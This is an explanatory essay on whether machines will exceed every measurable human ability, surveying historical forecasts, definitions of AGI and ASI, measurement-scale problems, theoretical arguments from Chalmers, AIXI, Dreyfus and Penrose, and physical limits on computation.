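# Will AI and robots come to exceed every measurable human ability?

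## What the claim says and what would count as exceeding people

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field that builds machines, mostly computer programs, to do things people use their intelligence for, such as translating a letter or proving a theorem. Almost since the first electronic computers were built, some researchers have expected these machines to overtake people at one ability after another until none is left, including physical work once the programs have robot bodies. Others expect AI to improve for a while longer and then slow down or level off for lack of money, energy, data or ideas, while people are still better at many things.

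"Machines will exceed people at everything" can mean very different things, so both sides of the debate can seem right. A pocket calculator already exceeds every living person at long division, but that does little to settle the question. To be testable, the claim must specify which people are competing and with what tools, whether one machine must win every test or different machines can win different tests, and whether a win still counts if the machine costs a thousand times as much as the person.

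### Seventy-five years of forecasts

The mathematician Alan Turing gave an early version of the claim in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (Turing, 1951), a talk for the BBC radio discussion programme *The '51 Society*. He thought it probable that machines, once they had begun to think, would soon "outstrip our feeble powers", and he expected them to take control at some stage. The talk concerned only thinking. A year earlier, Turing (1950) had proposed the imitation game, in which a judge trades typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. He counted it a merit of the game, which requires a machine only to type, that it draws a "fairly sharp line" between physical and intellectual capacities.

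The statistician I. J. Good also considered only the intellect, but set a higher standard. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so Good expected such a machine to design better ones. He thought it more probable than not that somebody would build the first ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, but nobody did.

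Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, included physical abilities as well as mental ones. His book *Mind Children* (1988) opens, according to a Kirkus review from that year, with the belief that robots with human intelligence will be common within fifty years. organism.earth's *All quotes from Hans Moravec* includes his broader prediction that soon "virtually no essential human function, physical or mental, will lack an artificial counterpart". A counterpart only matches a human function, but Moravec expected machines to go on to surpass people.

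Ten years later, Moravec's *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998) estimated how much computing power it would take to do the work of a brain. A robot vision program could do the work of a retina with about 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second). A brain is about 100,000 times as large as a retina, so 100 million MIPS ought to be enough for a brain, and Moravec expected cheap computers to reach that figure in the 2020s. He also compared the advance of computers to water rising over a "landscape of human competence". Arithmetic and rote memorization are in the lowlands, which flooded around 1950. Chess and theorem proving are foothills. The peaks are locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction, which nearly everyone does without effort. If the water kept rising at the same rate, it would cover these last, within another half century, or by about 2048.

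Moravec reviews his own changing forecasts for humanlike machine performance in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Preface* (1998). In 1978 he thought it might take as little as ten years, through a crash programme that wired together millions of microprocessors. In 1988 he predicted it would take forty years, on a $10,000 computer, and in 1998 he again predicted forty years, but on a $1,000 computer. Household robots had not arrived, which he called the one big exception to a decent record. He added that the new schedule was probably too bold in the short run and too timid in the long run.

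In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. In Scientific American's *The Coming Merging of Mind and Machine* (2008), the inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted that machines would show the full range of human intellect, emotions and skills, including physical movement, within a quarter of a century, and would then "soar past" people. Neither deadline has passed.

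Vinge also distinguished two kinds of "greater than human" minds. A weakly superhuman mind would be a human-level mind running very fast. A strongly superhuman mind would have thoughts of a different quality. Speed alone might never produce such thoughts, just as a dog's mind run at high speed for a thousand years of dog life might not arrive at a single human insight. In some of Vinge's routes to superhumanity, the superhuman intelligence is partly human, such as a person very closely connected to a computer, or a network together with its users. It isn't obvious whether the people or the machines should get credit for exceeding human ability in those cases.

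### Transformative AI, AGI, ASI and embodiment

Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy and society at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Because this definition concerns effects, AI could meet it while still doing worse than people on many tests. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) describe how this might happen in *From AGI to ASI*, a report mostly by researchers at Google DeepMind. If the mental work that today's AI can do becomes cheap and plentiful, they expect a "Cognitive Industrialization" that affects jobs, education and politics, even if the best models stop improving.

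As they use the term, artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a system that performs at about the level of the median person on most cognitive tasks. Since current models are already superhuman in many respects and weak in others, the first AGI will be far better than the median person at many tasks. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is a system that outperforms large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks. AlphaGo plays the board game Go better than any person, but it is not ASI because it can't do anything else.

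Embodiment means giving an AI sensors and a machine body, of any shape, so that it can act in the physical world. Genewein and colleagues imagine an advanced AI that extends itself through vehicles, robot bodies and swarms spread over large distances, but a footnote puts forecasts about general robotics outside their scope. With robotics excluded, it is safer to read "virtually all tasks" as mental work, although the phrase would literally include plumbing and ballet. On the safer reading, ASI could arrive without settling whether AI and robots will exceed every measurable human ability, because physical tasks such as plumbing would remain an open question.

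### Versions of the claim

AGI has to match a typical person, while Good's machine has to beat the cleverest person alive at each activity. ASI has to beat an institution, which Genewein and colleagues describe as roughly tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on a single problem for ten years. The ASI should also finish in about a tenth of the time.

They let these experts use only the technology available in 2010. The restriction matters because better tools make people more capable, so without it the human mark would keep rising. At the extreme, people could build an ASI, hand it the task and claim the result, and then no machine could ever beat them at anything. Vinge ran into the same problem in 1993, when he observed that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could probably get the top score on any written intelligence test in existence. Whether machines had surpassed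 people on those tests therefore depended on whether the workstation counted as part of the person's ability.

Genewein and colleagues consider and set aside a stricter definition, under which machines have exceeded people when a machine working alone does as well as the same machine with a large group of people helping it. People would then add nothing even when allowed every tool, including the machine. They prefer the less strict definition partly because the term "human obsolescence" could mislead, since somebody would still have to want the output even if people could add no mental work to it.

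Next, one winner or many. Let *m* stand for a measure, meaning a repeatable test with a scoring rule that people and machines can both take. Let H(*m*) be the best score that the human side reaches on it, with the membership of that side and its tools fixed in advance, and let S(*a*, *m*, *t*) be the score of machine *a* on that measure at time *t*. Read ∀ as "for every" and ∃ as "there is". The weak and the strong version are then:

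```
weak:     ∀m ∃t ∃a :   S(a, m, t) > H(m)
strong:   ∃t ∃a ∀m :   S(a, m, t) > H(m)
```

The weak version allows a different machine to win on each measure, at a different date. It can be true even if machines first beat people at chess in 1997 and at hairdressing in the year 9000. It can also be true if the list of measures has no end, because people can always think up another test, and there may be no moment at which machines have won on them all. Observation cannot refute the weak version, because it sets no date and a machine that loses today may win later. An argument could refute it by showing that on some measure no machine can ever score higher than people do. To make a claim that observation can refute, one has to name a year *T* and say that for every *m* on a stated list, some machine wins by *T*.

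The strong version of the claim requires a single machine that beats people on every measure, not just on average. Genewein and colleagues discuss AIXI, a mathematical ideal of an agent with the highest possible average performance over all computable tasks, with simpler tasks counting for more. No computer can run it exactly. They note that a more specialized program may still do better than AIXI on a particular benchmark (a standard test for AI systems). A machine with the best average performance could therefore still lose to people on the measures where people are the specialists.

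The weak and strong versions of the claim are closer than they look, though, if "one machine" can be a collection. Genewein and colleagues allow a single ASI to consist of millions of instances. If specialist machines could between them win every test by some common date, a program that recognised each task and passed it to the right specialist would combine them into one winner. This seems easy with software, but physical tasks would require a large collection of robots.

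The scoring rule also has to specify how often a machine must win. In 1996 the chess computer Deep Blue won the first game of its match against the world champion, Garry Kasparov, who then won three games, drew two and took the match. By Moravec's account, this was the first game a machine had won in such a match. For the next year, whether a machine had beaten the champion depended on whether one game was enough or it had to win the match. An improved Deep Blue won the rematch in 1997.

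A machine can beat people on score long before it beats them on cost. Moravec thought that the largest supercomputers of 1998 were close to the power of a human brain, but that nobody would use a $20 million machine to replace a person when millions of people were available for less. He argued that humanlike machines would make economic sense only when they cost less than humans. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI workload falls at least fourfold a year, a figure they call conservative. At a fourfold yearly fall, a job that needs $1 billion of computing today would need about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. If a team of people does that job as well as anyone can for $250,000, a machine that does it slightly better today already wins on score but won't match the team on cost for six years.

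### What "measurable" leaves out

The word "measurable" excludes a good deal, including consciousness. As Kurzweil wrote in Scientific American, no objective test can settle whether something is conscious, because tests reach only the correlates of experience, such as behaviour. A machine could win every contest that anyone can score, and we still wouldn't know whether it was conscious.

The claim also excludes one-off achievements. Einstein's discovery of general relativity in 1915 was clearly a feat of human ability, but nobody can rerun it as a fair test because a machine could learn the answer from published work. The claim excludes tests that only humans can take by definition, too.

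A larger and vaguer group consists of things that people rank with some confidence but have no agreed rule for scoring, such as musicianship, a happy childhood, or a good marriage. Anyone can invent a rule, such as counting notes played per second to measure musicianship. That count is repeatable and produces a number, but a machine that wins on it has shown very little about music. "Every measurable ability" is therefore broader than it sounds, because it includes any measure someone invents, however uninformative, but also narrower, because much of what people value in each other can be measured only through a stand-in.

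If the best people already get full marks on a test, a machine can at best tie with them, so the inequality S > H can never hold. Noughts and crosses has the same limit, because two careful players always draw. One could replace "exceeds" with "matches or exceeds", which makes the claim less interesting, or compare speed, price or the number of errors in a million tries instead.

Top scores also hide differences among the machines. Chess programs now play so accurately that they mostly draw against one another from the normal starting position, so organisers start them from lopsided positions to find out which is stronger. It is debatable whether this still tests how good they are at chess. The problem is worse for *general* ability well above the human level, which, according to Genewein and colleagues, nobody yet knows how to measure with a finite set of tests.

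### No scale with equal units

Even if we had all the test scores, people would want to know how fast the machines are improving, and whether that improvement is speeding up or slowing down. Gregory Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that these questions have no good answer for AI capability as a whole, because nobody has a scale for measuring it.

A statement about the shape of a curve needs a scale with equal units, so that one more unit means the same increase anywhere on the scale. Celsius has equal units, so the step from 20 to 30 degrees is half the step from 100 to 120. A statement such as "ten times better" also needs a true zero, which Kelvin has but Celsius lacks. Test scores have neither equal units nor a true zero when they are used to measure the ability behind the test. If one pupil gets six out of ten in mathematics and another gets four, the first is probably better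 at mathematics, but it would be absurd to say she is 50 per cent better.

Lewis describes two steps in getting from a score to the ability people care about. The first goes from the score to whatever the test measures, and the second from there to the ability. Even if both links are loose, scores will usually rank test-takers correctly by ability. But they show how large the differences in ability are only if both links are close to laws of nature.

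Statisticians have ways of building better scales out of many tests, and the research group Epoch AI uses one for its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines around 50 benchmarks and 200 AI models. The formula is

score = σ(α(C − D))

where C is the capability of the model, D the difficulty of the benchmark, and α a number for how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. The function σ is the logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. With α set to 1, a rise from 27 to 50 per cent counts as one unit of capability, and a rise from 27 to 88 per cent as three.

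Those units come from σ, which Epoch chose because it is the customary curve. According to Lewis, Epoch also tried a clipped straight line, and it fitted the scores about equally well. Without the assumption that every benchmark follows a curve of the same shape, the data determine only the order of the models. An earlier version of the index made the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5, two OpenAI language models, about twice as large as the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4, whereas many users had felt that the earlier step was larger. In Lewis's view, the index could not settle that disagreement.

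Researchers also design new benchmarks to separate current models, and those released since the start of 2024 do so about 1.5 times as sharply, on average, as older ones. The index starts rising faster in the same year. Lewis suspects that the change in benchmarks explains the speedup, but concedes that the evidence is far from conclusive, since a real acceleration in AI progress could produce the same pattern.

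Winning records are more solid in one respect, because ratings such as those used in chess can express true odds of winning. But the odds don't measure how much more able the winner is. Lewis imagines Alice, who is 10 per cent more productive than Bob. An employer who can detect differences of 1 per cent will hire Alice nearly every time, while one who can detect only differences of 50 per cent will hire the two about equally often, even though her productivity is the same in both cases. Similarly, a machine that never loses to a human may be only modestly better.

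An invented example shows how much depends on the scale. A system takes the same kind of exam every year and halves its error rate each time. Its results are written below in three natural ways.

| Year | Answers right | Questions per mistake | Times the error rate has halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 75% | 4 | 2 |
| 3 | 87.5% | 8 | 3 |
| 4 | 93.8% | 16 | 4 |
| 5 | 96.9% | 32 | 5 |
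| 6 | 98.4% | 64 | 6 |

Progress is flattening out when measured by correct answers, and by year 6 it has nearly stopped. It is exponential when measured by questions per mistake, and a straight line when measured by how many times the error rate has halved. All three measures are accurate, and more data about the system would not show which shape is the true one, but how the system is used might. Rare mistakes matter most in the controls of an aircraft, so questions per mistake, the middle column, is the more relevant measure there.

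Forecasts also depend on which column is used. Extending a straight line through years 5 and 6 to year 7 gives 7 in the halvings column, which is 128 questions per mistake. The same method gives 96 in the questions column and 100 per cent in the column of answers right, which would mean the system never makes a mistake.

An expert who gets one question in ten wrong scores 90 per cent, 10 questions per mistake, or about 3.3 halvings of the error rate, depending on the column. The system passes this expert between year 3 and year 4 in every column. Changing the scale can't affect who is ahead, or when one overtook the other, as long as it keeps the scores in the same order. It also can't turn an unchanged score into an improvement. Most versions of the claim that machines will exceed people are unaffected by such a change, since S > H depends only on which score is higher.

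Whether a machine or a person is "more capable overall" depends on how the measures are scaled and weighted, unless one of them leads on every measure. The machine might be better at mathematics and the person better at comforting the bereaved, and Lewis points out that there is no canonical way to weigh even mathematical against verbal skill. This is a reason to keep the awkward word "every" in the claim, because a side that leads on every measure leads under any weighting.

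The argument has limits, some of which Lewis grants. Some quantities already have meaningful units. A runner who takes 20 seconds over 100 metres is about half as fast as a professional sprinter, and the ratio is just as meaningful when a machine does a job for a tenth of the price. Hours are meaningful units too, which is part of the appeal of time horizons (the length of task that an AI can complete), but doubling the hours doesn't necessarily double the ability. People can also compare some gaps without a scale. For example, the gap in democracy between the United States and North Korea is larger than the gap between Iceland and the United States. Finally, thermometers were once about as crude as benchmarks are now, until theory and instruments improved together. Lewis hopes the measurement of AI will improve in a similar way but doesn't count on it.

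The forecast that capability will "level off" is harder to test than the forecast that machines will win, because an exam score that flattens just under 100 per cent is compatible with any amount of progress, as the table shows. A sceptic can fix this by naming a measure and a mark, for instance by predicting that no robot will ever fold laundry as fast as a good hotel worker. The test is then whether a machine ever passes that mark, whatever the shape of the curve.

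## Theoretical arguments that human ability is not a ceiling

Much of the case for expecting machines to beat people rests on test results and trends. There is also a general argument that needs no data about any particular machine:

1. Human brains and bodies are physical systems, so whatever people can do, some physical system can do.
2. No known law of nature puts the limit of performance at the human level.
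3. People have strong reasons to keep improving machines, and will go on doing so.
4. So, on each measure, machines will in time pass people.

The conclusion doesn't strictly follow, because physics may allow a machine that nobody ever works out how to build. The argument holds only if enough effort will find a better-than-human design wherever one exists. It also doesn't apply to tests on which people already get full marks.

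### Brains as machines

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, supports the first premise with the idea of brain emulation, which means simulating the inner workings of a brain closely enough to roughly reproduce its owner's behavior. He argues that every organ of the body seems to be a machine, meaning a system whose parts interact according to laws, and he sees no reason why the brain should be an exception. If people can one day simulate a brain in enough detail, the simulation will do what the brain does, even if nobody understands why it works.

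The philosophers John Searle and Ned Block have argued that a perfect copy of someone's behaviour might still lack a mind. Even if they are right, the copy would score the same as the person on any test. But if a non-physical mind steered the brain in ways that no machine could reproduce, human scores would depend on something engineers can't build. Chalmers has some sympathy for dualism about consciousness but finds little evidence for this stronger kind, though he doesn't regard the matter as entirely settled.

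He also offers an argument from evolution that helps support the missing assumption. Evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have some, ought to be able to produce it much faster. Opponents can reply that evolution may have needed an enormous amount of luck. We can't easily tell whether it did, because we could only find ourselves on a planet where intelligence evolved, however unlikely that was. The argument also supports only the claim that AI can reach the human level, not that it can go beyond it.

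### Room above the human level

On many measures the second premise is no longer in dispute. Cheetahs run faster than people, and calculators, chess programs and cranes have long been better at arithmetic, chess and lifting. For the remaining measures, Chalmers argues that it would be surprising if evolution had recently reached an upper bound on intelligence. Human brains had to run on about 20 watts and fit through a birth canal, constraints that don't apply to a data centre.

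Genewein and colleagues also think AI is unlikely to level off at or near human intelligence, at least if you count large groups of AI systems working together. They expect hard limits or diminishing returns in computing to determine where it stops, and there is no special reason for either to take effect at the human level. A more plausible reason for a plateau there is that today's systems learn largely from human writing, and an imitator might get no better than what it imitates. Genewein and colleagues accept that getting from AGI to ASI will probably require data that people did not produce, such as data from simulations.

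### Whether people will keep going

The third premise is about society. The laws of nature determine which machines are possible, but whether people keep paying for better ones depends on profits, wars and elections.

Chalmers uses the word "defeater" for anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems. Some defeaters are circumstances, such as a nuclear war or a shortage of resources, and others are motives, such as not wanting the machines or wanting to forbid others to build them. He thinks motives are the most likely defeaters, though he doubts that a ban could last indefinitely. When he discussed this at West Point, the cadets and staff agreed that the American government wouldn't try to prevent the research, because a foreign power might then build the machines first.

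If the claim has no deadline, a ban that lasts a century only delays the outcome. To make the claim false, a ban or a disaster would have to end the research permanently.

The word "every" makes the premise harder to defend, because people will stay ahead on any measure for which nobody bothers to build a machine. There is very little money in a machine that wins at conkers, for example, compared with one that writes software. One answer is that general-purpose machines will pick up such skills as a by-product, or will make specialist machines so cheap to build that a single hobbyist is enough. This seems likely to hold for conkers, but it is a guess about costs and hobbies, not a theoretical result.

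### From human-level AI to AI beyond it

Chalmers uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average person, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent person, and "AI++" for one at least as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. He argues that, unless something prevents it, there will be AI within centuries, AI+ within decades of that, and AI++ within decades of AI+. In 2010 he put the chance of human-level AI before 2100 at somewhat over one half, and said he would be surprised to see it within three decades.

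The step from AI to AI+ depends on whether AI comes from an "extendible method", one that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Having children is not such a method, because people can't easily improve it to get more intelligent children. Brain emulation may not be one either, since beyond some point, improving an emulation only makes it a more faithful copy of the brain. Machine learning is extendible, because developers can improve the learning algorithm or train the system for longer. Chalmers listed it in 2010 as one of several possible routes to AI, and companies now use it to build the leading systems.

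The step from AI+ to AI++ uses Good's argument that a machine better than people at designing machines will design an even better one. It assumes what Chalmers calls a proportionality thesis, that more intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If every generation is 10 per cent more intelligent than the last, the machines are over a hundred times as intelligent after 49 generations. But if the gain halves each time, from 10 per cent to 5 to 2.5, intelligence never rises more than about 21 per cent above its starting level.

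Chalmers suspects that small increases in intelligence lead to large improvements in what can be designed. He says that Turing's design ability was only relatively small steps above an average person's, yet Turing could design a computer while the average person could design nothing of importance. He also grants that the argument depends on how intelligence is measured, and that it can fail on a different scale, such as a logarithmic one.

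However, a machine doesn't need to be AI++, meaning far more intelligent than humans, to exceed them. It would still exceed them if progress stalled 21 per cent above the best human. Someone can therefore reject the idea of runaway self-improvement and still consistently expect machines to beat people at everything.

Exceeding every measurable human ability requires breadth, and self-improvement might produce superb programmers that are useless at anything else. Chalmers replies that a machine doesn't need an ability itself if it can create another system that has it. For example, a brilliant programmer with no sense of humour might still build a good comedian. Chalmers leaves open how far this argument extends.

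### What digital hardware adds

Genewein and colleagues list six advantages of digital systems over biological ones, all of which grow as computers improve. Two of them are faster input and output, and faster processing. A person needs six or seven hours to read a 100,000-word book, while a language model can take in several books within seconds. Nerve cells rarely fire more than a few hundred times a second, while a processor goes through several billion cycles in that time. The fastest nerve fibres carry signals at roughly 100 metres a second, and light in an optical fibre travels about two million times as fast.

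These ratios overstate the machine's advantage, because the brain's tens of billions of nerve cells work at once. Estimates of their combined computing power vary widely. Moravec estimated 10¹⁴ instructions a second, while Kurzweil, in Scientific American, estimated 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second. An Nvidia H100, an AI chip from 2022, performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which is ten times Moravec's estimate and a twentieth of Kurzweil's.

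Memory is another advantage machines have. People can hold only a handful of unrelated items in mind at once, but developers can buy more working memory for a machine. Today's systems have also memorised large parts of the internet.

The other advantages exist because an AI is software. It can move to a newer or more efficient computer. Its owners can also copy it exactly, including everything it has learned. A second surgeon takes as long to train as the first, but a company that has trained one program can run a thousand copies as soon as it has the computers. The copies can also share what they learn. Kurzweil's example was that if he learned French, he couldn't download it to anyone else. Identical AI systems can exchange recordings of their experience and even the changes that learning makes to their internal numbers, although a system can't always learn how to act just by observing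 another's experience.

Speed helps on tests with a time limit, and copying means that once one machine passes people on a measure, many others soon can too. Vinge's example of the very fast dog suggests that neither guarantees better thinking. Genewein and colleagues also note that analogue computing could in principle use less energy than digital computing, and that digital systems must convert signals whenever they deal with the physical world. The computer scientist Neil Lawrence has argued that people form deep abstractions because they can communicate so little at a time. Machines with faster connections might never need to form them.

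### Legg-Hutter intelligence and AIXI

In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who both later worked on *From AGI to ASI*, proposed a mathematical scale of intelligence that extends above human level. They define intelligence as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent is anything that chooses actions, and an environment responds to each action with an observation and a numerical reward. In one of their examples, the environment tosses two coins and pays a dollar if the agent correctly guesses the number of heads. Always guessing one head works half the time if the coins are fair, but a more intelligent agent would notice if they were biased and change its guess.

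The Legg-Hutter score of an agent π is

```
Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)      summed over every environment μ in E
```

Here E is the set of all computable environments whose total reward is at most 1, and V(π, μ) is π's expected total reward in μ. K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes μ. Each extra bit halves the weight, so an environment with a 10-bit description counts 1,024 times as much as one with a 20-bit description. The measure therefore favors agents that prefer simple explanations. Deep Blue scores very low because it plays only chess, which takes a fairly long program to describe. A crude agent that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward would score higher.

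AIXI is the agent with the highest possible score on Legg and Hutter's measure of universal intelligence. It treats every computable environment μ as a hypothesis about the one it is in, with an initial weight of 2^(−K(μ)), where K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that computes μ. It updates the weights after each observation and then picks the action with the highest expected future reward. People forget things and give up on long calculations, so they presumably score below this maximum.

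This argument is less conclusive than it looks, because the length of the shortest program depends on the programming language (more exactly, the "reference machine"), and nobody has found a principled way to choose one. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that an AIXI built on one reference machine can score close to the minimum when measured on another. They chose initial weights that make AIXI expect zero reward for ever if it departs from a fixed routine, so it never departs and never learns that the expectation is false. They also proved that any computable way of behaving scores close to the maximum on some reference machine. If human behaviour is computable, one could therefore choose a reference machine, though a very contrived one, on which a given person scores close to the maximum.

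On a more natural reference machine, AIXI sets an upper bound above human ability, but it doesn't show that engineers can build a machine that scores higher than people. No computer can run AIXI, because no program can work out K for every environment. The score itself is uncomputable for the same reason, so *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg, 2011) uses an approximation as a practical test. Programs that approximate AIXI improve with more computing power, but Genewein and colleagues note that the brute-force versions need very rapidly growing resources for steady gains.

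*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) gives the example of a purpose-built driving system, which starts with knowledge of our world and would drive better than AIXI.

### The same argument for bodies

The human hand shows that a physical system can do what a hand does, but the argument from brain emulation doesn't carry over to hands. A good enough simulation of a brain gives the same output as the brain because that output is information, whereas a simulated hand can't pick up a cup. Somebody has to build a physical hand, and the living one proves only that muscle, tendon and skin can do the job, which leaves open whether motors and rubber can.

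Machines can use parts and materials other than muscle and skin. Wheels have no counterpart in the human body, cameras can detect infrared light, and steel survives temperatures that destroy flesh. Other animals also show that the human body is far from the limit on some measures. Dogs, for example, have a much better sense of smell. If a different machine can be used for each test, no single robot has to both lift like a crane and sew like a sewing machine.

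How much this freedom helps depends on the rules of the test. A car beats every sprinter over 100 metres, but the rules of athletics exclude cars. If the rules require two legs and a body weight under 100 kilograms, the designer loses many of the easy options. Hands are probably the hardest case, because a task such as buttoning a child's coat needs strength, delicacy and touch in a small space. The palm side of one human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors. No known physical law prevents engineers from matching that, but this is a weaker reason for confidence than a working example.

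Copying helps less with robots than with software. A company can copy a robot's control program in seconds, but it has to manufacture every robot. A robot that learns by dropping real cups is also limited by how fast they fall.

### Dreyfus and skill without rules

In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a paper for the RAND Corporation, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus (1965) argued that computer programs left out three things people do when they think: they stay dimly aware of things at the edge of their attention, tell essential features from accidental ones, and tolerate ambiguity. A chess master can sense that one side of the board is weak without checking every piece. Dreyfus concluded that progress on activities that require these abilities would have to wait for "computers of an entirely different sort", of which the brain was the only existing prototype.

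Hubert Dreyfus's objection applied to programs that follow explicit rules, not to machines in general. Chalmers notes that Dreyfus allowed that the brain might be a mechanical system that works in some other way, in which case people could build another. Neural networks, which learn from examples, are at least a candidate for such a system. *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain*, a later essay by Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, treats modelling the brain as a rival approach to symbolic AI, dating back to the early 1950s.

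Learned systems have since done much of what hand-written rules could not. Wollowski's lecture notes *Alchemy and AI* (2024) report that Dreyfus saw stagnation in game playing, translation, pattern recognition and problem solving. Wollowski judged that by May 2024 neural networks outperformed people in all of these except problem solving. In mathematics, that exception no longer holds. Genewein and colleagues list candidate AI refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-standing assumption about how hard a basic logic problem is, and a proposed AI proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture about quantum computers. Computer checks have confirmed both results.

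Dreyfus seems to have been right about the limits of rules, and his point now supports the case for learning machines. *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones* (2026) discusses Cook Ding, a legendarily skilled butcher in an old Chinese story. Nobody could list if-then rules for every combination of wrist angle, force and bone. The paper argues that nobody could write such rules for robot hands either, and that the real breakthroughs with robot hands have come from trial and error and from imitation.

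Dreyfus also held, according to the encyclopedia article *Hubert Dreyfus*, that human-like intelligence needs a body and a social upbringing similar to ours. That may be true, but a machine can outscore people on a test without being human-like. *The Metaphysics We Train* (2026) accepts that deep learning avoids the problems of rule-based AI, but objects that these systems calculate what is relevant without caring about it. No scoring rule includes caring, so this objection does not affect the claim about measurable abilities.

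Harry Collins and Simon Thorne raise a more serious objection, because theirs concerns performance. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026) reports their argument that scientists decide which papers to take seriously by using knowledge that forms in conversation within small, closed groups of experts, which language models cannot currently reach. Researchers could test this by asking machines and specialists to predict which new papers a field will ignore. But if the obstacle is that machines are excluded from these conversations, it will last only as long as people exclude them. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, argues that language models can acquire tacit knowledge in a more limited sense, as rules that they never state but that causally affect their behaviour.

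### Penrose and non-computable understanding

The physicist Roger Penrose argues that human understanding is not computable. He builds on a theorem that the logician Kurt Gödel published in 1931. The theorem applies to any consistent formal system (a set of axioms and mechanical rules of proof) that can handle a moderate amount of arithmetic. Every such system has a "Gödel sentence", which amounts to "this sentence cannot be proved in this system" and is true but unprovable in the system. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem*, the philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that people can see that this sentence is true and a machine running the system cannot, so the mind is not a machine. Adding the sentence to the machine as a new axiom doesn't remove the limitation, because the enlarged machine has a new Gödel sentence.

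But a system's Gödel sentence is true only if the system is consistent, so a person must know the system is consistent before they can know the sentence is true. If human reasoning is a formal system, that system may be as complicated as the brain, and nobody could tell by inspection whether it is consistent. Chalmers (1995), in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, thinks this objection defeats Lucas's argument and the first of Penrose's two arguments.

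Penrose's other argument avoids the problem. Suppose a mathematician knows that her reasoning is F and that it is sound, meaning that it never proves anything false. Then she knows that F′, which is F plus the statement "I am F", is also sound. She can therefore see that the Gödel sentence of F′ is true. But since she knows that she is F, her reasoning is equivalent to F′, which can't prove that sentence. Penrose concludes that her reasoning can't be F or any other formal system.

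Chalmers blames the assumption that she knows she is sound. He shows that this assumption alone leads to a contradiction, whether or not she is a computer. Let G be the sentence "I do not believe G". If she believed G, she would be unsound. She is certain that she is sound, so she concludes that she doesn't believe G. But that is what G says, so now she does believe it. People may be sound, but they can't be unassailably certain of it. Mathematicians have made mistakes. Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof of the four-colour theorem stood for eleven years before Percy Heawood found the error. Penrose replies that such errors are correctable and that he means only "unassailable" truths, a term that his critic Drew McDermott finds far too vague.

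Gödel himself drew the more cautious conclusion that either the human mind surpasses every finite machine or some problems in arithmetic are absolutely unsolvable. In the second case, people might be as limited as machines.

Lucas claimed only that the mind beats any given machine in one respect. If he was right, no single machine could win on every measure. But each machine has its own Gödel sentence, which a different machine can prove. So if different machines may win different tests, and everyone gets the same questions, Gödel's theorem doesn't show that there is any test only people can win. It is also possible to write a question that a particular human can't answer correctly. The philosopher C. H. Whiteley's example was "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula", which other people can assert without contradicting themselves.

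Penrose suspects that the brain gets its non-computable powers from quantum processes in microtubules, tiny tubes inside cells. Stanley Klein doubts that such effects could matter in tissue as warm and floppy as the brain. Even if Penrose is right, the brain is still a physical system, and Chalmers points out that people could build artificial systems that use the same processes, although these wouldn't be ordinary computers.

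## Limits that bind any mind or machine

No known law of nature restricts any ability to brains, but no ability can improve forever. Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, argues in The Technium's *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* that intelligence is presumably finite because, as far as science knows, every physical quantity is. He then asks what evidence we have that humans are not already at that limit.

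The answer depends on how far the limit is above human performance. If it is far above, a machine's progress will eventually level off, but only after the machine has passed people. If the best people are already close to the limit, a machine can beat them by only a little, if at all.

### Energy and speed

The physicist Rolf Landauer argued in 1961 that erasing information has a minimum cost in energy. Erasing one bit, which means resetting a memory cell to 0 whatever it held before, gives off at least this much heat:

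```
E = k · T · ln 2
```

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, and T is the temperature in kelvin. Body temperature is about 310 kelvin and ln 2 is about 0.693, so each erasure takes at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. At that minimum, the brain's 20 watts, or 20 joules a second, would be enough for about 7 × 10²¹ erasures a second.

Even if each calculation erased a thousand bits, 20 watts would allow 7 × 10¹⁸ calculations a second, 70,000 times Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power and over 300 times Kurzweil's. Nobody knows how many erasures a thought takes, but on these figures the brain is well short of the limit.

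Today's chips are further from Landauer's limit than the brain is. An H100 draws about 700 watts to perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, so it uses 3.5 to 700 times as much energy per operation as the brain, depending on the estimate of the brain's computing speed. But Landauer's limit sets the minimum energy for each erasure and doesn't cap the total a machine can use. A 200-megawatt data centre has ten million times the brain's power supply, and a machine can use that power to beat humans on a test unless the rules forbid it.

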